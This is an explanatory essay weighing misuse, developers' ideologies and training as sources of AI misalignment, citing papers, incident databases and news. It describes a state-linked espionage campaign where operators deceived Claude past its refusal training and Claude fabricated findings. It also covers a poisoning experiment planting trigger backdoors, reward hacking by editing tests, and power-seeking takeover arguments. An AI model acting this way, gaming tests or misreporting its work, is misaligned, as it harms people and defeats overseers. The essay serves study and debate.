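# Whether AI misalignment comes from misuse, from developers' ideologies or from training itself

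## The three explanations and how to tell them apart

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is misaligned when it acts on aims or values that its developers did not intend. Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers and legitimate users do intend. For years mostly specialists discussed the subject, but it became front-page news in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. Coxon, who had earlier worked at its rival OpenAI, declared that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Carl Franzen, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, VentureBeat, 2026).

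People disagree about where dangerous AI behaviour comes from. One explanation is misuse, where a person deliberately uses an AI system, or tampers with it, to cause harm. Another is that developers put their own flawed beliefs into their systems. A third is that training itself can leave a system with goals that no user or developer wanted. These explanations call for different remedies. A company can ban a malicious user, and the public can press developers to abandon flawed beliefs, but neither step helps if the problem arises in training while everyone behaves well.

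### How a model is made

ChatGPT, Claude and similar systems run on large language models. Given some text, a large language model uses a huge collection of numbers, called weights, to assign a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers set the weights by training the model in stages rather than by hand.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text, much of it from the internet. For each word, the training program computes a penalty, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. The penalty is 0 if the model was certain of that word, 0.69 if it gave the word a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. The program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty and repeats this process through the text. A pretrained model can continue a sermon, a recipe or a ransom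 note because the text contained all of them.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant and to add safeguards, for instance by training on examples of polite refusals to harmful requests. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, each output is scored, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from human raters, from a second model that imitates the raters, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. The score depends only on the output, so two models that earn the same scores for different reasons receive the same reinforcement.

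Then the developer deploys the model, usually with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that come before the user's message. The model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Some models only answer questions, while others work as agents that take many steps with tools, such as running code or visiting websites.

Developers have a hand in every stage, and outsiders have a hand in more of them than one might expect.

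| Stage | What the developer decides | How users and outsiders can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Which text to collect and which to leave out | Anyone who publishes online may write some of the text, and an attacker can plant material in it |
| Fine-tuning | Which examples the model should imitate | Users' conversations can become examples; customers who fine-tune a model themselves pick their own |
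| Reinforcement learning | What earns a high score | Users' ratings can feed into the score |
| System prompt | The standing instructions, which the developer can rewrite in minutes | Businesses that build on a model often write their own |
| Deployment | Filters, monitoring and who gets access | Users make the requests, honest or otherwise |

### People who misuse AI

Franzen, who describes himself as a journalist and not a researcher, sees a much higher risk in AI that other humans have "misused, trained, and sent off on destructive missions" than in AI that turns hostile on its own. He argues that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's continued existence. If one turned hostile anyway, he says, people could fight it with comparably powerful AIs that had stayed on their side.

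This argument depends mainly on the claim that intelligence brings goodwill, which nothing in the stages of training guarantees. Rewarding a model for good code improves its coding whether or not it also comes to care about people. The appeal to friendly AIs assumes that developers can reliably make them, which is the point in dispute. The word "trained" also implies that a malicious person can train destructive aims into a model. If so, training can produce such aims, and the remaining question is whether it can do so when nobody intends it.

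### Three meanings of "ideology"

People who blame developers' ideology for misalignment use "ideology" in at least three senses, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

In the most familiar case, partisan politics, a chatbot leans left or right because its makers do or because they told it to. A speech by US Vice President JD Vance in December 2026 is part of this dispute. Partisan slant is one of the easiest kinds of belief to put into a model on purpose, since a developer can choose slanted examples for fine-tuning, instruct the raters, or add a line to the system prompt.

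Other critics blame the profit motive. In Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026), the media scholar Nick Couldry argues that a "profound misalignment" with the goals of human life is inevitable when very powerful computation serves almost nothing but economic ends, including corporate profit, competition between nations and "abstract efficiency". His main example is *An Alien Mind* (2026), a post in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported that the company was becoming less able to check its models by reading their chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. Couldry thinks that would be grounds to stop in any reasonable world. Pachocki proposed only to pace the next step, in which AI systems take over their own improvement, and gave competition as the reason for taking it at all.

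Couldry also reports that OpenAI pulled its GPT-6.1 Astra model three weeks later, when it was due for release, so commercial pressure does not always lead to a release. More importantly, he takes the technical problem as given. He uses the profit motive to explain why a company presses on with models that it cannot check, but that motive does not explain how one of them acquired an unwanted aim. Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Separating AI’s Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems*, likewise ask readers to separate the technology from the social and political system around it. They see the gaps in that system as the main influence on how people develop and use AI.

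"Ideology" can also mean the laboratories' own beliefs about superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Andrew Brown (2026), in *Screaming in a windowless van*, writes that the "misalignment" of AI is really that of its programmers. He builds on *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices* (2026), a newsletter essay by a practitioner who signs only as Sam. On their account, the people who run the laboratories formed their idea of AI from bad science fiction and from the systems that came before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Those systems learned by reinforcement and did best at games. Each had a final goal, such as winning at Go, and could fairly be said to have intermediate goals as well. They see this as the origin of the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that is asked for paperclips and takes disastrous steps to make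 more of them.

Brown adds that a pure language model has no final goal and only ranks next words. He concludes that the ethical frameworks meant to guide Anthropic's Claude models are "pointless on a deep technical level", because a machine with no representation of the world cannot understand what its actions will change.

If that were right, it would count against the training explanation as much as against the laboratories' ethics. Brown describes pretraining well enough, but his picture fits the later stages of training badly. Pachocki says the results that convinced OpenAI it could scale up the training of reasoning models came in mid-2023, and those models now operate computers and carry out research projects. Brown also quotes Sam's admissions that feedback from raters mostly does shift a model's behaviour the way the raters want, and that training at such a scale has "magical-seeming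 implications" for how much of the world's structure a model represents. Both admissions count against Brown's conclusion.

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres trace the laboratories' beliefs further back. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, they argue that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system able to do practically any intellectual work, rests on values with roots in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They say that discriminatory attitudes from that tradition persist among the builders, resulting in systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" helps the builders escape accountability. DAIR's *TESCREAL* lists the seven outlooks in the acronym as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism,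 rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Jaiswal (2025) summarises the paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle* and highlights a more practical complaint, that AGI would have "undefined" applications. An engineer can test a translation program against its purpose, but it is much harder to decide how to test a system meant to do everything.

Beliefs about superintelligence influence what a company builds and how fast it builds it, but that alone doesn't explain misalignment. These beliefs become a model's values only if someone writes them into the examples, the scores or the instructions, and in that case they should be visible in those materials.

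### Goals that nobody wanted

Pachocki is a prominent proponent of the view that training can go wrong even when nobody wants it to. In a passage highlighted in Manton Reece's blog post *Alignment and distrust* (2026), Pachocki calls generalisation the "fundamental challenge of AI alignment". As models grow more capable, they meet situations increasingly unlike those in their training, and they can fail to apply the values they learned there.

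Misalignment can arise from the way training scores a model. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever its code passes a set of tests. The goals "write correct code" and "make the tests pass" earn the same scores as long as correct code is the only way to pass. Training may leave the model with either goal, and the difference appears only when the model gets a chance to edit the tests. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, and goal misgeneralisation when a model has learned a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. In this example, the problem comes from tests that were slightly too easy to satisfy, not from the developer's malice or ideology.

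*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) sets out the standard argument for why a stray goal in an AGI would be dangerous and not merely a nuisance. Almost any final goal gives a system a reason to acquire power and resources, because they would help it achieve that goal. If the system is strong enough to disempower humanity, it has a reason to do that too.

They consider two objections. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that extreme power may serve a goal no better than moderate power does, and that a takeover has drawbacks as well as benefits. They answer that developers have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals ("maximise pleasure", as against "have fun tonight"), for which more resources generally do help, and that the drawbacks of a takeover would be small for a sufficiently superior system. The other objection is that a trained system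 may have no single goal to maximise, only a bundle of competing habits triggered by particular situations. They reply that anything worth calling AGI would be able to plan, and that training selects habits for their usefulness, which favours seeking power. They claim only that the argument is credible, and they think establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

### What counts as misuse and what as misalignment

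In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) distinguish misuse from misalignment by who the adversary is. In misuse, it is the user, who intentionally instructs an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent, as when a hacker gets its help to attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, it is the AI system itself, which knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. The paper adds two areas with no adversary. The first is mistakes, such as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. The second is structural risk, which arises from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault.

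Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" broadly. In a footnote, they include a model with an "instinctive" bias and a model that training has left honestly believing that its developer is wrong and that some harmful act is good, so an AI can be hostile in their sense without malice. They warn that the areas overlap, since a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights. They separate the areas because measures against bad users differ from measures against a bad model.

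DeepMind's definitions of misuse and misalignment both depend on the developer's intent, so they miss a case central to the ideology explanation. If a developer deliberately trains a model to push a creed, and the model pushes it on an honest user, this is neither misuse nor misalignment, because the user isn't hostile and the model is doing what its developer intended. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, would count this as misalignment, which it defines as a conflict with human values "irrespective of developer intentions". It is clearer to call the values a developer puts in on purpose instilled values, whether good or bad, and to keep "misalignment" for cases where the model goes beyond what the developer meant, such as when an instruction about tone produces opinions that the developer would disown.

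The definitions also make it hard to say that misalignment comes from misuse. When a hacker gets a model to write malware, the model has failed to refuse as the developer wanted, but the aim is the hacker's and not the model's. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that catastrophic misuse of AGI takes a fair degree of alignment, because nobody could set up a dictatorship with a system that did not reliably follow orders. They therefore think many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely.

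The slogan, then, is nearly self-contradictory as a description of a single event. It does make sense as a factual claim about a particular model's history, that somebody's earlier misuse shaped the values the model now has. Grey and Segerie write that misuse can enable misalignment "by corrupting training processes". For example, an attacker might plant material in the training data (data poisoning), or someone with access to the weights might fine-tune the model on vile examples.

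### Objections to the division

In *Misalignment and misuse*, Katja Grace (2020) distinguishes misuse, misalignment and accidents by who wanted the bad outcome. In misuse, the people involved wanted it. In misalignment, the AI wanted it and its human creators did not. In an accident, nobody in power wanted it, and it happened through error. Grace doubts that these categories help much with realistic cases.

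Then she introduces Bob, who is wondering whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy and will determine whether his firm thrives or struggles. Many companies find such systems profitable, but the systems' real goal is for certain businesses to nominally succeed, and in the long run they gather resources and influence to that end. Bob suspects that they will control everything within several hundred years. He probably buys one anyway, much as firms run petrol vehicles while believing that climate change will be a catastrophe. Eventually the systems put all the resources in the universe into many thriving twenty-first-century businesses, which makes the future worthless.

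Bob's case could fit any of three categories. It looks like misalignment because the strange values that won were the AI's. It also looks like misuse, because Bob knowingly chose the outcome over a long and glorious human future in which his business did less well. And it could be an accident, if the legislators and manufacturers who let the decision fall to people like Bob did so by oversight. Grace concludes that Bob and the AI "chose it together", and that this is a natural way for an economy to destroy the future.

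Bob's case shows that a scheme can't work if it gives each disaster a single label. The causes of the harm are still fairly clear. Bob's purchase would be harmless if the systems didn't have odd values, and the systems would never get resources to act on those values without buyers like Bob. Because the harm needed both, it can be prevented in two places.

David Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects for a different reason, that the labels excuse people. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future.) He thinks most such risk from AI is structural, like climate change. To him, "accident" suggests something unpredictable, when the danger was painfully obvious and people did not take it seriously enough. "Misuse" suggests a supervillain, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world and most people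 are just selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in exchange for a large benefit to themselves. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a primer he recommends, includes mixed cases like these. In one, engineers trade safety for performance and a passenger dies in a crash, which could be blamed on the incentives or on some incompetence by the engineers.

A developer can be to blame for a goal it never wanted if it should have foreseen the goal, tested for it or held the model back. People do conclude that nobody is to blame for a goal because nobody wanted it, and Krueger objects to this reasoning. In the comments on Krueger's post, Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, noted that a presidential commission investigated the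 "accident" at Three Mile Island and assigned lots of blame. OpenAI may likewise have to answer for its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, whether or not anyone at the company wanted it.

The commenters also defended the distinction itself, not just the terms for it. Byrnes contrasted an AGI that kills every human when the people who turned it on didn't want that with one that does so when they did. He wrote that newcomers tend to hear the deliberate version however often he says he means the unwanted one, so it is worth having terms for the difference. Rob Bensinger agreed that what counts is whether the developers intended the bad result. He argued that a disaster caused by a would-be dictator who fails to align his AI belongs with the unintended ones, since it doesn't matter what you wanted to do with an AI if you can't get it to do it.

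Krueger asked whether "intend" meant that developers sought an outcome or only that they could predict it. He wrote that a known side effect is not an accident. Byrnes came to think that "accident" and "misuse" make a poor pair, because neither word fits a case where two countries each tell an AGI to win a war and the AGIs together kill everybody. He still saw a "pretty solid" line between what designers specifically intended and what they never wanted. That distinction is the one that matters for an inquiry into where bad behaviour starts.

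Richard Ngo goes further than Krueger and would drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on his research at OpenAI, he argues that the distinction dates from when AIs were tools. Someone who misuses an agent tells it to do something on its own, and what follows looks much the same as if the agent had acted unprompted. The defences also overlap, because a company has to monitor both its users and its models and can use much the same equipment for each. A model that will turn against its developers poses a similar technical problem to one with a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour), because in both cases some set of inputs radically changes what the model does.

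Ngo thinks the size of the actor matters more. Openly released AI models look alarming if the worry is terrorists with bioweapons, but they might even be welcome if the worry is states with bioweapons, because those states will have the AI regardless and openness helps the defence. He therefore proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for any mix of people and AI systems that is trying to seize power illegitimately. He says defenders usually do not need to know who is in charge inside the coalition.

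This argument is persuasive for someone who has to contain an attack already under way, but less so for someone who wants to prevent the next one. Ngo grants that the two processes differ in "the very first bit", which is the cause of the attack. That cause might be a criminal's order or something left over from training, and arresting the criminal would not fix a problem that came from training.

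### The four questions

Investigators can ask four questions about a case before deciding which explanation fits it. Did anyone want the harm? Did the developer mean to instil the value behind it? Would it have happened with honest users and a developer without an ideology? What change would have prevented it? The set of answers would be different for a case caused only by misuse, only by developers' ideologies or only by training.

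| | Misuse | Developers' beliefs | Goals from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone want the harm? | Yes, a user or an attacker | Perhaps not, though the developer wanted the value that led to it | No |
| Did the developer mean to instil the value? | No | Yes | No |
| Would it have happened with honest users and no doctrine? | No | No | Yes |
| What would have prevented it? | Stronger safeguards, tighter access or cleaner data | Different values or instructions | Different training, or tests that caught the goal in time |

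To "want" the harm here means to seek it. Foreseeing it matters for blame but doesn't count as wanting it. Published principles, training examples and system prompts partly record what the developer intended. It is harder to tell whether the harm would have happened with honest users, because nobody can rerun a real incident with different people. Researchers can come closer in an experiment, where they train the same model twice, change one ingredient and compare the results.

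Real cases will often have more than one cause, as Bob's does. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which did not fit cleanly into any single category. If a better filter would have stopped the harm and so would better training, the case has two causes, and a developer who installs the filter still has to deal with the training.

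## An espionage campaign and planted training data

People can misuse AI by directing a finished model to do harm or by tampering with training data. The first kind of misuse is much better documented, and the best-known example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025.

### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company labels GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified the authorities and some of the targets.

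The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run groups of Claude agents against several targets at once. The agents mapped networks, found and exploited weaknesses, tested stolen credentials and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of this tactical work on its own.

People picked the targets and made the main decisions, approving the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of what to take. In one example from Anthropic, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while the human operator took two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the attack.

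The operators, not Claude, had the harmful aim. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work, but the operators got around that training by lying about their purpose. Such lies could fool even an assistant with exactly the aims its developer intended. Training could still be part of the remedy, because a Claude that was better at spotting deception might have refused.

Claude's errors hindered the attackers. It frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The attackers' difficulties also fit Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument that serious misuse requires a system that reliably follows orders.

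There is reason to be cautious about the details, because nearly all of them come from Anthropic, which sells the model and argues in the same report that Claude is crucial for defending against such attacks. The report names no victims and leaves out the technical traces, such as network addresses and file signatures, that other defenders could compare with their own records. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues hacking campaigns, is more guarded than Anthropic about the culprit and describes the group only as having a "likely" link to China.

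Anthropic inferred the 80–90% figure from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and it covers only tactical work. Choosing a target takes a person a few minutes, so it barely affects the figure, but it determines who gets attacked. If sceptics are right that people did more of the work than Anthropic estimates, the case is an even clearer example of misuse.

Other groups have since misused Claude. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware research, tags the 2025 report with one group label and Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report with 37.

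### What incident counts show

A single campaign can't show how common misuse is compared with other causes. The largest body of evidence on that is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label these incidents by cause, intent and type of harm, and it labels about half of them intentional. "Malicious actors" is the largest category of harm, and the vast majority of incidents in it are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The share of incidents labeled intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share attributed to humans rather than AI.

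The labels come from the AI Risk Repository, a related MIT project for which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and classified those described clearly enough (*The AI risk repository*, 2026). The table compares their results with an automated classification of 988 incidents on the AI Incident Database's site. The rest in each case are "other" or unclear.

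| | Risks named in frameworks | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 42% | 71% |
| Caused by humans | 38% | 28% |
| Intentional | 35% | 42% |
| Unintentional | 35% | 57% |

The 71% of incidents labelled "AI" may include misuse, because the label covers any harm that arises from a system's own actions, "such as generating harmful content", and someone may have asked for that content. Of the 988 incidents, 416 are classed as intentional, but only 281 are attributed to humans and 8 to "other", so at least 127 must be classed as both intentional and caused by AI.

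The other labels don't match the three explanations either. "Human" covers both improper use and the choice of poor training data, so it mixes misuse with developers' mistakes. "Intentional" includes systems that somebody deliberately programmed to show a bias, which would count as instilled values.

The database's classification by type of harm is more informative. It puts 283 incidents under malicious actors and 261 under AI safety, failures and limitations. Of those 261, 253 involve a lack of capability or robustness, meaning the system did not work well enough. That leaves eight for everything else in the category, including AI systems that pursue goals of their own. On these figures, recorded misuse outnumbers recorded misalignment of that kind by at least 35 to 1.

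The incident counts are strong evidence that misuse causes more of the harm people report today, but much weaker evidence about which cause is more dangerous. Of the 283 malicious incidents, 277 involve fraud or influence campaigns, and only six involve cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. Few people would conclude from this that AI-assisted hacking is a minor concern, and the eight incidents in the other category are no better a guide to the danger from unintended goals.

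A raw count also gives every incident the same weight. In one entry from 2026, scammers used an AI-generated picture of a missing puppy to get a Florida couple to pay a fake vet's bill. That entry counts as much as an attack on 30 organisations. The tracker does rate severity, but people find it hard to agree on. When two experts independently rated ten incidents for the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), their agreement on severity was only "fair". All the models tested did well on the labels for cause, intent and timing, though ten incidents is a very small test.

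Records of past incidents can't include harms that haven't happened yet. This gap matters more for unintended goals than for fraud, because a model might act on such a goal only once it had greater abilities or weaker supervision. Slattery and colleagues' repository includes possible future harms, but it counts how often experts name a risk rather than estimating how likely or severe it is.

The totals also depend heavily on who reports incidents and who searches for them. Daniel Atherton, who compiles the database's roundups, told TIME that all the reporting so far is "a fraction of the lived realities of everybody experiencing AI harms". Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election prompted a search back through the country's local coverage. At least 15 of the 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026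 concern Kosovo, most of them faked political images or videos, and a search elsewhere would have produced a different mix.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, monitors news articles automatically and lists about 17,600 AI incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Reporting probably overrepresents misuse too, because the victim of a scam usually finds out, whereas someone who gets subtly bad advice from a model may never notice.

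### The Pravda network

Tampering with what AI systems read is harder to detect than a scam, and researchers disagree about how well the most prominent attempt, the Pravda network, has worked. Since April 2022, this group of about 150 websites has republished claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, estimates that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. Very few people read them, and one of the English-language sites gets only about 955 visitors a month, which suggests that the network is aimed at search engines and AI systems.

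NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of 450 answers, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%. About one answer in eight linked directly to a Pravda article that contained a false claim.

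Seven months later, a smaller study reported much lower rates. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites appeared in 34 (8%), usually in answers that rejected the claim or cautioned that it was unverified. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

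Part of the gap comes from how each team worded its prompts. NewsGuard tested every claim with a neutral prompt, one that assumed the claim was true, and one that tried to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting round safeguards. A third of its results are therefore closer to a test of whether a malicious user can get propaganda out of a chatbot, which doesn't require any tampering.

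Individual questions were also worded differently. Ukraine's president had not banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social, but NewsGuard asked why he had, while Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim and added only a warning to be cautious. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its coding scheme.

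Alyukov and colleagues also doubt that the Pravda network caused the errors by manipulating the models, a tactic known as "LLM grooming". They blame data voids, topics on which little reliable information exists. They reason that if grooming had worked, Pravda sites would turn up in answers to all sorts of questions. But the sites never appeared in answers to the three questions about widely debunked claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. All 34 references were in answers to narrower questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

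Data voids explain the citations better than they explain the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers but never cited a Pravda site, while Copilot supplied 28 of the 34 citations, so most of the false answers have no visible connection to the network's websites. Gemini might have picked up its false claims in training or invented them, and the study can't show which. Alyukov and colleagues think invention is unlikely because several chatbots supported false claims when asked the same questions, but they acknowledge that they didn't test for it.

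Data voids and deliberate manipulation can also occur together. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids to influence chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues think the Pravda network is unlikely to be using this strategy, since it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not other outlets cover the subject. Even so, if a chatbot finds only propaganda on a topic, both the lack of journalism and the people who published the propaganda contributed to its answer.

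These studies provide little evidence about training. Many chatbots search the web while composing an answer, and NewsGuard describes the network as targeting chatbots' "retrieved data". Retrieving a page does not change the model's weights, so blocking the page ends its influence, at least until the same claim appears on another site. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had repeatedly cited Pravda sites. Developers commonly train models on Wikipedia, so the network's material could also enter training data, but the finding does not show that it has changed a model.

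### The 250-document experiment

Researchers have to plant text in training data themselves to find out whether it can change a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, did this on a large scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. In their main experiment, they trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights (parameters) each.

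The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The team wanted to create a backdoor, so that the model would write normally until it saw the trigger and then produce gibberish.

The researchers measured gibberish by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average of the penalty −ln *p* over the tokens in a text. A perplexity of 50 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, and the increase in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training.

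Earlier research assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, trained on 260 billion tokens, that would have meant about 155,000 documents of this length. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would explain why the extra clean text didn't dilute the attack.

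The planted backdoor was largely harmless, since it only made the model produce nonsense after a phrase that nobody would normally type. In its summary of the experiment, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code or bypassing safeguards, which researchers had previously found harder to plant. It adds that the main obstacle for attackers is getting their documents into the training data.

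In one of two smaller experiments, the team resumed training a half-trained model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

In the other experiment, the team fine-tuned a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so that it refused harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. This is a more serious kind of backdoor, and its success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. But an attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, which is much harder than posting text on the public web.

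The result with 250 documents does not show that the Pravda network, with its 3.6 million articles a year, must have succeeded. The planted documents had little competition because hardly any other text contains the trigger phrase, while articles about the war in Ukraine compete with a huge amount of other writing on the same subject. The experiment is a better guide to obscure claims that nobody else has written about, which are also the topics on which Alyukov and colleagues found Pravda citations.

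### The four questions

The espionage campaign fits the description of pure misuse. The operators intended the harm. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such requests and didn't mean to instil anything that led to the harm. It would not have happened with honest users, whatever the developer's ideology. Tighter access, better detection or a model that was harder to deceive could have prevented it. Anthropic responded by improving its filters for cyberattacks, though stronger safeguards can also change how a model treats honest users.

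Planted training data also begins with someone who wants harm and a developer who doesn't want the resulting behaviour. The question about honest users is harder to answer here. The model would never have learned the behaviour without the attacker, but the behaviour is now part of the model, so an honest user who happens to enter the trigger will set it off. The developer may not know it is there. An attacker who planted an aim instead of gibberish, or added one by malicious fine-tuning, would leave the model misaligned as a result of misuse.

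On the evidence so far, the Pravda network falls between the two cases. Its operators want chatbots to spread false claims, and users can receive those claims without doing anything wrong. But the best-documented way the claims reach chatbots is through web searches, which don't change the model.

To protect a model from a backdoor, the developer would have to keep the poisoned documents out of the training data, or find the backdoor afterwards and train it away. Closing accounts or blocking a propaganda site would not remove a backdoor from the model's weights.

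## The political lean of chatbots and government rules on it

US Vice President JD Vance blamed the politics of AI developers for what their chatbots tell people. At Samford University in Alabama on 1 December 2026, he described the creators of virtually every powerful model as extremely secular and extremely progressive, "with the possible exception of Elon Musk". He warned that if the public could not hold these developers to account, they would "embed their worldview" in everything their models tell users, according to webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026).

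Vance argues that AI developers share a progressive and secular outlook, and that nobody outside the companies can stop them from building it into their models. Because people rely on those models for information, he reasons, the developers control what people see, which he considers a threat to free speech. His one example was Claude rewriting a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender.

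Musk's own argument is older and concerns safety more than speech. In December 2022 he wrote on Twitter that training an AI to be "woke" meant training it to lie, and that the danger was deadly. He assumes that developers reward models for false but politically acceptable statements, and that a model trained this way learns a broader habit, such as deceiving people or meeting impossible demands in terrible ways. If such a model becomes powerful enough, it could do great harm. Musk often cites HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which is ordered to take a crew to an alien monolith without telling them about it and starts killing them.

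Both arguments are right only if models have a political lean and developers put it there. Musk's argument also requires that the lean consist of falsehoods, and that training a model to say false things affect its other behaviour.

### How far chatbots lean

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, measured political views indirectly by having 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what the writer probably thought of the person. American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favorably than Chinese models answering in Chinese, which described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favorably.

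American models also differed from one another. Google's Gemini was the most favourable to figures associated with progressive causes, while Grok, from Musk's company xAI, was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled Grok more than Gemini, which fits poorly with Vance's description of a uniform industry with Musk as the exception. The paper's title also goes further than its evidence. Buyl and colleagues know which company made each model and where it is based, but they did not survey the creators' views or try to identify what caused the differences.

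In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans rate answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On average, both Democrats and Republicans thought that most of the models leaned left. They rated OpenAI's models as the most left-leaning and xAI's as the second most, even though Elon Musk had founded xAI partly to avoid such a slant.

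By October 2026 Grok seemed to have shifted toward Republicans. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. GPT picked the Democrat even in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

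OpenAI objected that Convovo had used the developer interface, and that ChatGPT users have a different experience. Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, reports that the consumer apps refused to answer the question. Parikh later used simple prompts to get around their refusals and received largely the same recommendations.

A forced choice between candidates shows which one a model favours but not how strongly, so a model that only slightly favours Democrats can still name the Democrat almost every time. Studies closer to everyday use find much smaller effects.

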